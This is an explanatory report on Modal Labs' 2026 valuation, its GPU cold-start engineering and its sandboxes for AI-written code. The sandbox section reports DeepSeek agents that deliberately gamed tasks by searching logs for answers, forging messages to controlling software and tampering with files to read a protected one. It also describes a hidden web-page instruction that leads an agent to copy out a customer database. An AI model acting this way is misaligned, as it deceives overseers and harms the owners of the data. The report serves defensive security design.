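# Modal Labs' $4.65 billion valuation in May 2026

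## What Modal sells and what a startup valuation means

Modal Labs is a New York company that rents out computing power to businesses that run AI models or AI-written code. On 21 May 2026 Reuters reported that Modal had raised $355 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, up from $1.1 billion the previous September. Seetharaman (2026), in *Exclusive-Modal Labs valued at $4.65 billion as AI coding takes off*, named two venture capital firms, Redpoint Ventures and General Catalyst, as the lead investors. Erik Bernhardsson, Modal's chief executive, put the rise down to AI coding, which he said had been "driving everything" for six months.

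Modal's $4.65 billion valuation stood for less than five months. In October 2026 the company raised another $750 million at a valuation of $15.75 billion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*. Judging the May figure requires some knowledge of what Modal charges for and how investors value a startup.

### Renting GPUs by the second

Suppose a small company runs an app that turns a typed request into a song. The model behind the app has already been trained, through a long computation that set its billions of internal numbers. The company now has to run the model each time a user asks for a song, which is called inference. Training and inference both usually run on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once and that are expensive and, in 2026, scarce.

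Many companies don't need to find GPUs because they pay OpenAI or Anthropic to run models for them. The song company runs its own model, so it has to find GPUs itself. When Modal (2026) announced the May round, it argued that more businesses were doing the same, taking models that anyone can download and adapting them with their own data.

On an ordinary day the app needs 10 GPUs. One evening a song spreads on social media, and for an hour the app needs 100. If the company rents 100 GPUs around the clock, it pays for 2,400 GPU-hours that day and uses 330, or about 14 percent. If it rents only 10, most of the evening's new users get long waits or error messages.

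In *How we achieved truly serverless GPUs*, Modal engineers Frye, Belotti and Bubna (2026) call this ratio GPU allocation utilization. It is the GPU-seconds spent running the customer's program divided by the GPU-seconds paid for. They put it at 10 to 20 percent in many organizations, and cite a 2024 industry report in which most organizations stayed below 70 percent even at peak demand. Modal sells the remedy, and the engineers admit that a reader might accuse them of "talking our book". But the basic problem exists regardless of their figures. Unlike training runs, which engineers schedule, user requests can arrive at any time, so a company that wants to serve them all has to pay for enough GPUs to meet peak demand, while its revenue depends on average demand.

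One answer is serverless computing, in which the customer hands over its program and the provider runs it, so the customer doesn't rent or manage particular machines. The provider starts more copies when requests increase, stops them when requests fall, and bills for the time they run. Modal lists an Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, at $0.001192 a second, or about $4.29 an hour. At that rate, the song company's 330 GPU-hours would cost roughly $1,416. Reserving a hundred GPUs for 24 hours would cost $7,200 at $3 an hour, the rate Modal assumes for a traditional cloud.

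Few customers have traffic this uneven, and the saving shrinks quickly as demand becomes steadier. Modal's worked comparison sets 75 reserved GPUs, which cost $5,400 a day, against an average of 50 serverless GPUs at $3.95 an hour, which cost $4,740 a day, a saving of 12 percent. But the $3.95 matches the H100 rate on an earlier Modal price list. At $4.29, the serverless bill rises to about $5,150 and the saving falls below 5 percent. With reserved GPUs at $3 an hour and serverless ones at $4.29, serverless is cheaper only if a customer's average use stays under about 70 percent of what it would otherwise reserve, so a business with steady traffic is better off reserving.

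### The wait for a new copy

The arithmetic also assumes that the extra 90 GPUs are ready when the crowd arrives. Each new copy of the song program runs in a container, which packages the program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. If a container is already running and free, it takes the next request immediately. Otherwise, the user waits while the provider starts one. Modal's customer guide, *Cold start performance*, calls this a cold start.

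Frye and colleagues break the wait on an ordinary cloud into four steps. First, the provider finds a machine and checks that it works, which takes minutes to tens of minutes. It then loads the program and its files, which takes minutes more. Starting the program on the machine's ordinary processor adds tens of seconds, and getting it ready on the GPU can take tens of minutes.

Modal's larger rivals describe the same obstacles. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, estimates that copying a container of 15 to 20 gigabytes can take four to six minutes per machine, while the customer pays for an idle GPU. Google Cloud describes the last obstacle as moving the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from storage into the GPU's own memory.

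By Modal's measurements, the whole sequence can take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, so more than half of the song company's busy hour would pass before the new copies could handle any requests. A customer that has waited that long for capacity also tends to keep it after the spike, because the next spike is hard to predict, and so pays for idle chips anyway. Serverless billing for GPUs therefore makes sense only if cold starts are short. Modal spent its first years shortening them, to about 50 seconds in its engineers' example.

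Some waiting remains, but customers can pay to avoid it by keeping a minimum number of containers running at all times or leaving containers on for longer after demand drops. Modal bills for those containers while they are idle, according to the same guide, so its pricing page's promise that customers "never pay for idle resources" needs qualification. Customers can still choose how much idle capacity to buy, which is much better than renting enough for peak demand. Suno, a company that generates songs with AI, scales up to thousands of GPUs on Modal and back down to almost none.

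Modal rents computing capacity in bulk from cloud companies and resells it, as SiliconANGLE's *Serverless AI infrastructure startup Modal Labs seals $355M funding round* (2026) explains. By May 2026 it had 13 such suppliers, up from five a year earlier. Modal adds the software that finds a free GPU in this pool, starts the customer's container on it and meters the seconds. Pooling helps because customers peak at different times, so GPUs that one company releases at midnight can go to another company where it is morning. Modal, rather than the customer, pays for the idle time that remains. To make money, it has to keep its pool busier than its customers could keep their own machines and buy computing for well under what it charges. The second was getting harder in the months before the round because, as Seetharaman reported, computing power had become more expensive and harder to find.

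A second product, Sandboxes, explains why Bernhardsson credited coding. An AI model that writes software has to run its code to test it, and running unchecked code on a company's own computers is risky. A sandbox is an isolated, short-lived environment for running that code. It needs much the same machinery as the song app, since it has to start fast, run briefly and shut down, and the customer again pays by the second.

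### From a share price to a valuation

Modal is a private company, so its shares have no daily market price. They get a price when the company sells new shares to investors in a funding round. Startups label these rounds by letter after an initial seed round, and Modal's May 2026 round was its Series C. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), describe a valuation as what a company is worth, as determined by an analyst or agreed between the company and its investors. The valuation determines how large a share of the company investors get for their money.

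A hypothetical company has 90 million shares, and an investor agrees to put in $100 million at $10 a share. That price values the existing shares at $900 million, which is the pre-money valuation. The company issues 10 million new shares and receives the cash. Its 100 million shares are now worth $1 billion at $10 each, which is the post-money valuation. The investor owns 10 percent of the company. The earlier owners' stake has fallen from 100 percent to 90 percent even though they sold nothing, which is called dilution.

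The share an investor gets depends on whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. If the $900 million were post-money instead of pre-money, the same $100 million would buy 11.1 percent of the company instead of 10 percent. Modal's $4.65 billion valuation is post-money, so it includes the cash from the round. Some of the investors had bought in at a lower price.

Investors paid only $100 million in the invented deal. The other $900 million comes from multiplying the number of old shares by the price of the new ones, which is questionable because the two are usually different kinds of shares. Founders and employees typically hold common shares, while venture investors buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights. These may include a say in choosing directors, some protection if the company later sells shares at a lower price, and a liquidation preference, the right to be paid first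 if the company is bought or winds up.

The preference matters most when a company sells for a low price. If the invented company sells for $300 million and the investor has the right to get its original investment back first, the investor takes $100 million, or $10 a share. The remaining $200 million goes to the holders of the 90 million common shares, who get $2.22 a share. If the company sells for $2 billion instead, the investor does better by giving up the preference and taking its 10 percent, and every share gets $20. A preferred share gets much more than a common share in the first sale and the same amount in the second, so it is worth more on the day of the deal, even though a headline valuation counts both at the same price.

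Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) estimated how much difference this makes in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*. They collected the share terms of 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, from legal filings and used a model to value each class of share separately. Reported post-money valuations were on average 48 percent above fair value, and for 14 companies the excess was more than 100 percent. Some of the terms gave investors much stronger protection than the simple preference in the example. Thirty percent of the unicorns had agreed to pay recent investors before all others, and 15 percent had guaranteed them a return if the company went public. After adjustment for such terms, almost half of the 135 fell below $1 billion.

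That average doesn't justify cutting Modal's valuation by a third. The results depend on a model and on the terms each company agreed to, and they vary widely. Modal announced the valuation and main investors for its Series C, but not the rights attached to their shares. The finding does show that, if the newest shares carry better terms than the old ones, $4.65 billion is more likely to overstate the combined worth of Modal's shares than to understate it.

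### A year's revenue from one month

Investors in a fast-growing startup rarely have several years of profits to examine, so they look at revenue, especially recent revenue. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). It is usually calculated by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve.

Suppose the invented company had revenue of $10 million a month from January to November and $25 million in December, for a total of $135 million. Its annualized revenue at the end of December is $300 million, more than twice its revenue over the past twelve months and more than it has ever taken in during a year. An investor who buys in at a $1 billion valuation can correctly describe the price as either 3.3 times annualized revenue or 7.4 times last year's revenue.

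The higher figure is defensible. If December marks a new level and the company keeps growing, $300 million is too low an estimate for the coming year, and the old $135 million is no use for predicting it. But if one customer ran an unusually large job in December, $300 million is far too high, and a single month isn't enough to tell which is the case.

Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is a related but stronger term. Palazzolo, in *AI Startups' Revenue Disclosures Get Worse*, describes it as typically the past month's subscription revenue times twelve, and as a crucial number when investors decide what to pay for shares. "Recurring" made sense for software sold by the seat and by the year, but it fits pay-per-second computing badly. Walker (2026), in *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments*, passes on a list that counts usage-based revenue as revenue but not as recurring revenue,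 because nothing guarantees that it will come in again next month. The song company, for example, likes Modal because its bill falls when its traffic does, which also means Modal can't count on that revenue. In May, Modal reported over $300 million in "annualized revenue", the more modest term.

Outsiders have few ways to check such figures. Private companies don't file quarterly accounts with the SEC as listed ones do, and venture investors don't necessarily audit the companies they back. *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* (Garfinkle, 2025) makes the latter point and reports that six investors said founders were counting trial projects, one-time deals or contracts not yet in force as recurring revenue. None of Garfinkle's examples involves Modal, but Modal's revenue figures also come from the company itself.

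## 2021 to 2025: a cloud built to start programs quickly

Erik Bernhardsson began work on Modal, which he intended for data teams, in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. He had spent seven years at Spotify and six as chief technology officer of the mortgage firm Better.com. *What I have been working on* (Bernhardsson, 2022) explains that testing a change to a data program meant packaging it in a container, sending it to the cloud, starting the job and fetching the logs. This took anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. He wanted code on a laptop to be running in the cloud within a second.

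Docker and Kubernetes, the standard tools for packaging and managing containers, were too slow for that, so he decided to write replacements, including his own file system. Most people he told about the plan, including investors, said he was "nuts". Akshat Bubna, an early engineer at the data company Scale AI, joined as co-founder in August 2021, according to *Modal*, Gupta's profile for the research firm Contrary. The two worked for a year without customers and for another six months without revenue.

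The venture firm Amplify Partners led Modal's seed round and announced it in February 2022, when Bernhardsson had recruited a team of four. Sacra's *Modal Labs* puts the round at $7 million. Amplify Partners' *Modal* (2022) dwells on the founders' medals in programming contests and gives almost no detail about the product. The first real demand came later that year with Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model that anyone could download but that needed a GPU to run well.

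In October 2023 Modal opened to the public and announced a $16 million Series A led by Redpoint, which brought its total funding to $23 million. Modal (2023) still described its goal as a "technology stack for data teams", but it now gave generative AI as a reason those teams needed more computing.

Lux Capital, an existing investor, led the Series B, which followed on 29 September 2025. In *Announcing our $87M Series B*, Bubna (2025) gave a post-money valuation of $1.1 billion. His text puts the amount raised at "more than $80M", but Axios (2025) also reported $87 million. Palazzolo and Muppidi, in *Another AI Cloud Startup Becomes a Unicorn*, had earlier reported talks for about $75 million at a pre-money valuation of $1 billion. If that valuation held, raising $87 million would bring the post-money valuation to $1.087 billion, which rounds to the announced figure, and give the round's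 investors about 8 percent of the company.

Palazzolo and Muppidi also mentioned doubts about the profit margins of startups that resell GPUs. A plain reseller is easy to replace because its customers can rent directly from the same clouds. Modal argued to investors that its software wastes less of each GPU it rents.

### Paying for the peak

That waste lowers GPU allocation utilization, the share of paid GPU time spent running the customer's program. Frye and colleagues give the example of a company that reserves 140 GPUs to cover its highest expected demand. If its demand averages 28 GPUs over a day, its utilization is 20 percent, and each GPU-hour of useful work costs five times the hourly rate.

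The ratio counts a GPU as busy whenever the customer's program is running on it, however little the program does. Engineers who train large models often use a stricter measure, the share of the chip's theoretical arithmetic speed that the model uses. Renting GPUs only when needed doesn't improve the second measure, which depends on how well the program is written.

Startup time determines how many spare GPUs a company has to keep. Suppose that at the busiest time of day demand rises by two GPUs a minute. A company that wants to keep up must have enough spare GPUs to cover the growth that occurs while new ones are starting:

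spare GPUs = growth in demand per second × startup time in seconds

The company needs about 67 spare GPUs if a new copy of the program takes 2,000 seconds to start, but only two if it takes 50 seconds. With an average demand of 28 GPUs and the spares running all day, utilization is 29 percent with 67 spares and 93 percent with two. Real demand fluctuates more than this, and a careful operator would keep fewer spares at night. Even so, most of the savings come from reducing startup time, and Modal worked on each of the four stages of startup.

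### Idle GPUs, ready in advance

Modal can't make the cloud companies deliver machines faster, so it rents machines before its customers need them and keeps a small buffer of idle GPUs shared by all its customers. When a customer needs another copy of a program, Modal places it on an idle GPU at once and orders a replacement in the background. When demand falls and the buffer grows too large, Modal gives machines back.

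The GPUs in the buffer also have to work. Frye and colleagues found that GPUs fail far more often than other hardware, including hard disks. Modal tests each machine briefly when it starts, then watches for errors and runs the most demanding diagnostics weekly.

The buffer takes tens of minutes off a cold start, more than the other three remedies combined. It is also the only one that costs Modal money every hour, though pooling customers whose demand peaks at different times keeps that cost down.

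### Choosing which machines to rent

Modal rents machines from many clouds, whose prices and availability change constantly, so it has to keep deciding which machines to take. *Linear Programming for Fun and Profit* (Weld and Sharif, 2025) formulates this choice as a linear program, a problem in which the cost and all the constraints are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers.

In the simplest version every machine has eight GPUs of the same kind. Let R be the number of GPUs that customers have requested and B the size of the buffer. For each type of machine i, let cᵢ be its hourly cost, Lᵢ the most that the supplier will provide and xᵢ the number Modal should run. The problem is then:

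minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to 8(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ≥ R + B

and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every type i

In an invented example, customers request 96 GPUs and Modal wants a buffer of 24, so it needs 120 GPUs, or 15 eight-GPU machines. Cloud A has five machines at $16 an hour each, Cloud B has six at $20, and Cloud C has 20 at $26. Modal pays the least by renting all five from A for $80, all six from B for $120 and four from C for $104, a total of $304 an hour. Any other plan would replace a cheaper machine with a more expensive one or rent more than 15.

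Without the buffer, Modal would need 12 machines and pay $226 an hour. The buffer adds $78, about a quarter of the total bill in this example, because the extra machines all come from the most expensive cloud.

Clouds don't always have the machines they advertise. Suppose B refuses Modal's request after the fourth machine. Modal's system records four as the new limit for B and solves the problem again. The answer is now five machines from A, four from B and six from C, for $316.

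A short script that buys the cheapest machines first would have found both answers, but it can fail when jobs have different requirements. For example, one job might need five machines in Europe while another needs five anywhere. A cheap European cloud has five machines at $16 an hour each, an American cloud has plenty at $20, and a second European cloud has plenty at $30. If the script places the flexible job first, that job takes the $16 machines and the other must use the $30 ones, for a total of $230 an hour. Running the flexible job in America instead lowers the total to $180.

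Modal's actual problem has many such constraints. When Weld and Sharif wrote, customers could choose among seven kinds of GPU, list several in order of preference, request specific amounts of memory and restrict a job to certain regions. Jobs that don't need a GPU can run on any machine, including one with GPUs.

Modal solves it with the simplex algorithm, which dates from the 1940s. Each possible plan is a point in a space with one dimension for each type of machine, and each constraint cuts off part of that space with a flat boundary. If a cheapest plan exists, at least one is at a corner of the remaining region. The algorithm moves from corner to corner as long as the cost falls. In the first invented case, it stops at the corner (5, 6, 4), where the boundaries set by the limits on A and B intersect the boundary set by the 120-GPU requirement.

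The number of corners can be enormous. With every machine type included, Modal's solver, a free Google program called GLOP, sometimes ran for several minutes. Weld and Sharif now discard many types in advance, which makes the results slightly less accurate, and report solve times of a fraction of a second. Gage (2025) reports in *How Modal built a data cloud from the ground up*, published by Amplify Partners, that the system runs every few seconds. It alternates between slower runs that reconsider every variable and faster runs that hold some fixed.

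Weld and Sharif say that the solver saves Modal millions of dollars a year. They give the example of a period when clouds were offering hundreds of Nvidia's H200 chips for 20 percent less than the older and weaker H100, and the solver chose the H200s. A person watching prices could have spotted that deal too, but the solver has the advantage of checking all the prices against all the jobs every time it runs.

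### Loading only the files a program reads

Once a copy has a machine, it needs its files. These come in a container image, which bundles the program with its libraries and much of an operating system. For an AI program, the image is often 8 gigabytes or more. Docker and Kubernetes normally download the whole image, unpack it and write out every file before the program starts. Modal (2024) found that images downloaded at about 2 gigabytes a second but unpacked at only about 80 megabytes a second, because unpacking used a single processor core. A large image took about a minute to unpack.

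Most of that minute is wasted. Brooker (2023), an engineer at AWS, cites research by Harter and colleagues in which containers loaded only 6.5 percent of their data on average. The rest includes time-zone and language files for the whole world, which few AI programs open.

Modal starts a container after loading only an index, a file of about 5 megabytes that lists every file in the image and where to find its contents. The index loads in 100 milliseconds or less. When the program opens a file, Linux passes the request to Modal's own file server, which only then fetches the contents, a technique called lazy loading.

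A weakness of lazy loading is that the program has to wait for each file as it runs. Loading PyTorch, a library that most AI programs use, takes more than 20,000 file operations, one after another, according to *Memory Snapshots*, a Modal guide for customers. Speed therefore depends on how near the files are. The table uses the waiting times and storage prices that Modal published in 2024, with each wait multiplied by 20,000.

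| Where the file is | Wait per read | 20,000 reads in a row | Storage cost per gigabyte per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's memory | up to 100 nanoseconds | 0.002 seconds | $2.00 |
| The machine's solid-state disk | 100 microseconds | 2 seconds | $0.10 |
| A cache server nearby | 1 millisecond | 20 seconds | $0.15 |
| A regional delivery network | 100 milliseconds | 33 minutes | not given |
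| Central cloud storage | 200 milliseconds | 67 minutes | $0.015 |

These are worst cases, since many operations don't fetch new data and Modal's file server reads ahead. Linux fetches 128 kilobytes at a time by default, and Modal raised that to 32 megabytes. A trial setting of 1 gigabyte caused severe delays for customers.

But the table shows why storing files centrally and fetching them on demand isn't enough. Gage reports that an early Modal prototype read every file from a network server that answered within a few milliseconds, yet a container still took 8 to 10 seconds to start.

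Modal's remedy was a shared cache that stores each file under a hash, a short code computed only from the file's contents. Identical files get the same hash even if they belong to different customers, so Modal needs to keep only one copy. Docker reuses whole layers of an image, so it misses many duplicates, such as the same library in two different layers. According to Gage, some of the images that customers often run on Modal share more than half their files.

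The first customer to load PyTorch on a new machine has to wait for the slower storage, but the next one finds most of the files already on the disk or in memory. The cache works better as more customers run the same libraries, which gives a large provider an advantage over a new one with the same software.

Saving a minute makes a large difference to a program whose remaining startup takes seconds, but only a modest one to a large language model that needs several minutes. The method is also widely known. Brooker describes a similar system in AWS's Lambda service, and *Seekable OCI* (Thompson, Mesard and colleagues, 2026) presents one that works with ordinary container images. *CoFS*, a 2026 paper, already treats on-demand loading as the state of the art and tries to reduce its overhead.

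### Starting from a saved copy

Once its files are available, the program still has to start. In *Memory Snapshots*, Belotti (2025) counted 26,000 requests to the operating system from the one line of code that loads PyTorch. Every new copy of the program repeats this work and gets the same result.

Since January 2025, Modal has let customers skip most of a program's startup. The program starts normally once, and Modal pauses it just before it takes its first request. Modal then saves the program's memory, its list of open files and the state of the processor. Later copies load this snapshot and continue from the same point. The saved memory is usually between 100 megabytes and 10 gigabytes. A restored program can begin running before all of it has arrived, because the system first fetches whatever data the program is waiting for.

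An earlier security decision made snapshots easier. Customers can run any code on Modal, so Modal puts a Google program called gVisor between their containers and the machine's operating system. gVisor does much of an operating system's work itself, so it already keeps the records needed for a snapshot.

Belotti reported that snapshots cut the start time of a program that only loads PyTorch from 5 seconds to about 1, and of one that runs Stable Diffusion from 13 seconds to 3.5. But snapshots can cause odd errors. If a program picks a random number before the snapshot, every restored copy has the same number, which is a problem if the program uses it as a unique label. Some restores also fail, and Modal then starts the container normally.

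The first snapshots left out the GPU, where an inference program does most of its startup work. There the program copies the model's weights into the GPU's memory and prepares the inference engine, the software that feeds requests to the model. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used free engines. When vLLM starts, it translates parts of the model into code for the specific chip and records sequences of GPU operations to replay them quickly later. Each of these steps can take from tens of seconds to minutes, although the results take up little memory.

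Nvidia supplied the missing piece in its driver, the software that controls the GPU. Capelo and Weld (2025), in *GPU Memory Snapshots*, describe how Modal uses it:

1. Modal blocks new GPU operations and waits for the running ones to finish.
2. The driver copies the GPU's memory and settings into the machine's main memory and releases the GPU.
3. Modal takes an ordinary snapshot of main memory, which now includes everything that was on the GPU.

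To start a new copy, Modal restores main memory, the driver moves the GPU's part back, and the program resumes.

Modal has published several measurements of the effect. Capelo and Weld reported the fastest run for each program. Modal (2025) reported medians for Ministral 3 3B, a small language model. Frye and colleagues reported means from more than 10,000 cold starts of a model of about 1 gigabyte, including any wait for a machine.

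| Program | Measure | Without GPU snapshot | With GPU snapshot | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, speech to text | fastest run | 20 s | 2 s | 10 |
| vLLM, Qwen2.5-0.5B | fastest run | 45 s | 5 s | 9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | median | 118 s | 12 s | 9.8 |
| vLLM, Qwen 3 0.6B | mean | 95.7 s | 13.8 s | 6.9 |
| SGLang, Qwen 3 0.6B | mean | 83.7 s | 17.5 s | 4.8 |

The means are the best guide to what customers get, because they include slow starts as well as fast ones, but they come from Modal's own tests on very small models. Reducto, a customer that extracts data from documents, had a similar improvement, cutting its cold starts from about 70 seconds to 12.

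From February to April 2026, Modal restored about 15 million copies from GPU snapshots, and they ran for more than 2 million hours in total, or about eight minutes each on average. A wait of a minute and a half is long for a program that runs for eight minutes, so the customers who use the feature have good reason to. Frye and colleagues count only a few hundred organizations that use either kind of snapshot, while Bubna put Modal's customers in the thousands in September 2025. In its guide, Modal still labels GPU snapshots an alpha, or early, feature and warns that most programs need some rewriting to work with them or to benefit fully.

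### Large models and mixed hardware

The biggest limitation of GPU snapshots is with programs that use several GPUs at once. The GPUs exchange messages constantly, and if one stops responding during a snapshot, the others often wait for it forever. Modal's guide therefore lists GPU snapshots as generally incompatible with such programs. Customers mostly use snapshots for models from a few gigabytes to a few tens of gigabytes, including speech models and smaller language models. The largest open models need many GPUs, so they have to start without snapshots, which is slower.

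That may change, because NVIDIA is developing its own system for saving and restoring inference programs and plans to support several GPUs, and even several machines, in a future release. Modal's customers could then use snapshots for larger models, but so could the customers of any other cloud that adopted the system.

Snapshots also don't speed up the copying of weights, which Modal moves at a few gigabytes a second with or without a snapshot. At 3 gigabytes a second, a 1-gigabyte model takes a third of a second, a 100-gigabyte model 33 seconds and a 1,000-gigabyte model about five and a half minutes. A snapshot can even slow down a program that spends most of its startup time loading weights. The models in Modal's main test were so small that this problem barely appeared. Frye and colleagues think that special servers holding the weights close to the GPUs could make loading three to ten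 times faster or more, but describe such servers as expensive and difficult to build across many clouds.

A snapshot also may not work on every type of machine, because it may contain instructions that only some processors support. Belotti's example is an AWS machine that lacks a particular multiplication instruction and would crash if it received a snapshot from a machine that has it. Modal therefore keeps several snapshots of the same program, about six if it uses no GPU and two or three if it needs a specific GPU. It makes each one only when the program first runs on that type of machine, so some early starts are slow, and Modal has to make new snapshots whenever the customer updates the program. The solver saves money by choosing whatever machines are cheap, but each additional type of machine makes snapshots less useful.

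### Forty times or a hundred

On 12 May 2026, nine days before Modal announced its Series C, Frye and colleagues reported that the four remedies together cut startup time from 2,000 seconds to about 50, making startup 40 times faster.

The buffer and the file system together cut the time from 2,000 seconds to 300, and snapshots cut it from 300 to 50. Since the file system saves about a minute, the buffer must save roughly 1,640 of the 1,950 seconds, or 84 percent. The buffer, which keeps idle GPUs ready, is also the easiest of the four remedies for a rival to copy if it has enough money and customers.

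In the funding announcement, Modal said it had improved cold starts "by 100x with GPU snapshotting". It gave no baseline, and the figure is hard to reconcile with its engineers' results. Frye and colleagues put the typical gain from GPU snapshots at four to ten times.

Some unusual program may well have reached a 100-fold speedup with snapshots. Modal's guide calls the possible speedup "unbounded" because it depends on how much work a program does and how little data it leaves behind. A program that computes for ten minutes and produces only a few hundred megabytes could reach 100. Modal may instead have compared the 2,000-second start on an ordinary cloud with its own fastest starts. Dividing 2,000 by the 13.8 seconds for vLLM gives about 145, but that compares different programs and counts time saved by the buffer as time saved by snapshots.

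The 40-fold figure is the better one for a customer who would otherwise rent each new machine from an ordinary cloud. An investor has more reason to compare Modal with other serverless providers. A rival that keeps idle GPUs but has neither lazy loading nor snapshots would need about 360 seconds to start the same program, so Modal would be about seven times faster. Modal would be six times faster than a rival that also had lazy loading. That remaining advantage depends on snapshots, which rely on Nvidia's driver and don't yet work for most programs running on more than one GPU.

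## 2023 to spring 2026: sandboxes for code written by AI

Modal built its fast starts for programs that its customers had written. In 2023, according to Modal's Series C announcement, some customers began using them for programs that an AI model had written moments earlier. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to find the trend in a spreadsheet. The model writes a short program to do this, and the company behind the chatbot has to run it somewhere to get the answer.

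Unread code like this can do damage. *Build an AI coding platform that scales to millions of monthly sessions* (Liu and Frye) reproduces a 2024 conference slide in which a user complains that a coding agent deleted every JSON file (a common type of data file) on a machine without permission. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes worse trouble with agents trained by the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek. One agent searched every file on its machine for a piece of text, opened a file that exposes the operating system's internals, and crashed the system. Another ran a command that prints the same line forever and filled tens of gigabytes of storage. A third was supposed to attack a separate target machine but attacked its own machine instead.

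Those were accidents, but other DeepSeek agents deliberately tried to pass their tasks without doing the work. They searched the platform's logs for answers and tried to forge messages to the software that controlled them. One tried to read a protected file by swapping its contents with those of a file the agent could open. The swap damaged the disk's records and shut down the file system.

A company that runs code for the public also has to expect deliberate attacks, so it wants each program to have its own files, strict limits on what it can access, and an environment the company can delete afterwards.

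### A weekend prototype

Bubna wrote the first version of Modal's Sandboxes over a weekend in 2023, according to a 2026 account by Amplify Partners, which owns part of Modal. Amplify calls the claim "both true and misleading". Modal had already spent years on the parts a sandbox needs, including fast container starts, the file system and the scheduler. Most of the work on the first version was deciding which commands to offer customers.

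In Modal's original product, a developer hands over a function and Modal decides how many copies to run. The copies are identical, so any of them can handle the next request, and the developer never deals with a particular one. Programmers call this style declarative because the developer declares what should run and lets the provider manage it.

Sandboxes are imperative, meaning that the customer's program gives the orders itself. An agent that fixes bugs might use one as follows:

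1. The customer's program asks Modal for a sandbox, choosing the container image and the amount of memory. Modal returns a handle, a reference to that particular sandbox.
2. The program uses the handle to attach storage that contains the project.
3. The AI model proposes a command, such as running the project's tests. The program runs it in the sandbox and sends the output back to the model.
4. The model reads the output and proposes another command, and so on until it considers the bug fixed.
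5. The program collects the changed files and closes the sandbox.

By the fourth step this sandbox differs from every other one, so Modal can't send the next command to whichever copy is free. It also can't close the sandbox when it is idle, because the model may still be generating its next command. These waits take up most of a typical sandbox's running time. Huang and colleagues found that about 90 percent of DeepSeek's sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5 percent of the processor capacity they had requested.

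Idle sandboxes cost little to host, since hundreds can share a machine, but they also bring in little money. Modal charges for the customer's reservation or its actual use, whichever is larger, according to *Trusted infrastructure for untrusted agents*, a product page from December 2026. The default reservation, an eighth of a processor core and 128 megabytes of memory, costs about two cents an hour. An H100 at $4.29 an hour brings in the same revenue as about 200 of these sandboxes, so Modal needs either very large numbers of them or customers whose sandboxes do heavy work.

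### A second kernel between the code and the machine

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory, disks and network, and programs use system calls to request access to them. Ordinary containers on the same machine share one kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that the software that runs containers often has access to most of the kernel's system calls. Felipe Huici, head of the cloud company Unikraft, pointed out in a talk covered by InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* that the Linux kernel contains tens of millions of lines of code. A program that exploits a serious bug in any part it can reach may be able to take over the machine and read other customers' data.

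gVisor, the Google program that Modal puts between containers and the machine, deals with this by acting as a substitute kernel. Suppose a program asks for its own identification number. gVisor catches the request and answers from its own list of running programs, so the request never reaches the real kernel. Some requests do need the real kernel, such as reading from a disk, and gVisor then makes its own call from a short list of permitted ones. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to break both gVisor and Linux, which share no code. gVisor's developers also wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

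gVisor has to imitate Linux feature by feature, so a program that needs a feature it lacks won't work. Catching every request also adds some work to each one.

The main alternative is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses the processor's hardware to isolate it from the real machine. AWS's Firecracker runs small virtual machines, usually called microVMs. Huici considers the name marketing, since a microVM is just a virtual machine that Firecracker has started.

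Virtual machines have the better reputation for security, and gVisor's own documentation calls them "the gold standard of workload isolation". The hypervisor is much smaller than Linux and has a narrower job than gVisor, so an attacker has less to exploit. Neither method stops attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing.

gVisor and microVMs differ less in startup speed than either side's marketing suggests, and both start fast enough for an agent that works for 15 minutes. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises starts in milliseconds because gVisor doesn't boot a second kernel. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Firecracker microVMs used by E2B, a rival of Modal, boot in under 200 milliseconds. Huici woke a sleeping virtual machine in about ten milliseconds.

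Memory matters more, because it limits how many sandboxes fit on a machine. Each microVM has its own kernel and tends to keep memory it no longer needs, while gVisor returns unused memory to the host. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers on one machine but only 800 microVMs. Its containers don't use gVisor, so these figures are only a rough guide to gVisor's advantage. That advantage may be shrinking. In a test, Huang and colleagues cut the peak memory use of microVMs by 40 percent by letting them share cached files.

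gVisor's clearest advantage for Modal is with GPUs. It relays a program's GPU requests to Nvidia's driver on the host, so a sandbox can use a GPU at nearly full speed. Agents need this when they run machine-learning experiments or process video. DeepSeek, which uses both containers and Firecracker, runs its short GPU jobs in containers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes Modal's GPU support as stronger than E2B's. But the relay has a cost in security. The requests reach Nvidia's code on the host, so gVisor offers less protection against a bug in the driver than against one in Linux.

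AI companies isolate their sandboxes in different ways. The coding company Cursor runs each sandbox in its own Firecracker virtual machine, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training system that uses gVisor. DeepSeek reserves Firecracker for work that needs stronger isolation. Modal no longer relies on gVisor alone, since a marketing page with figures from October 2026 lists "VM and gVisor isolation".

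### No passwords by default

Neither kernel helps if the customer gives the agent a password it shouldn't have. Suppose an agent can log in to a company's customer database and reads a web page with a hidden instruction to copy the data elsewhere. The agent can obey without escaping the sandbox, because it already has permission to read the database.

By default, a Modal sandbox holds no credentials for the rest of the customer's account. An ordinary Modal function can start other functions and read stored passwords, but a sandbox can't do either unless the customer gives it access. Code that takes over a sandbox can damage the files inside it but can't use the account to start GPUs.

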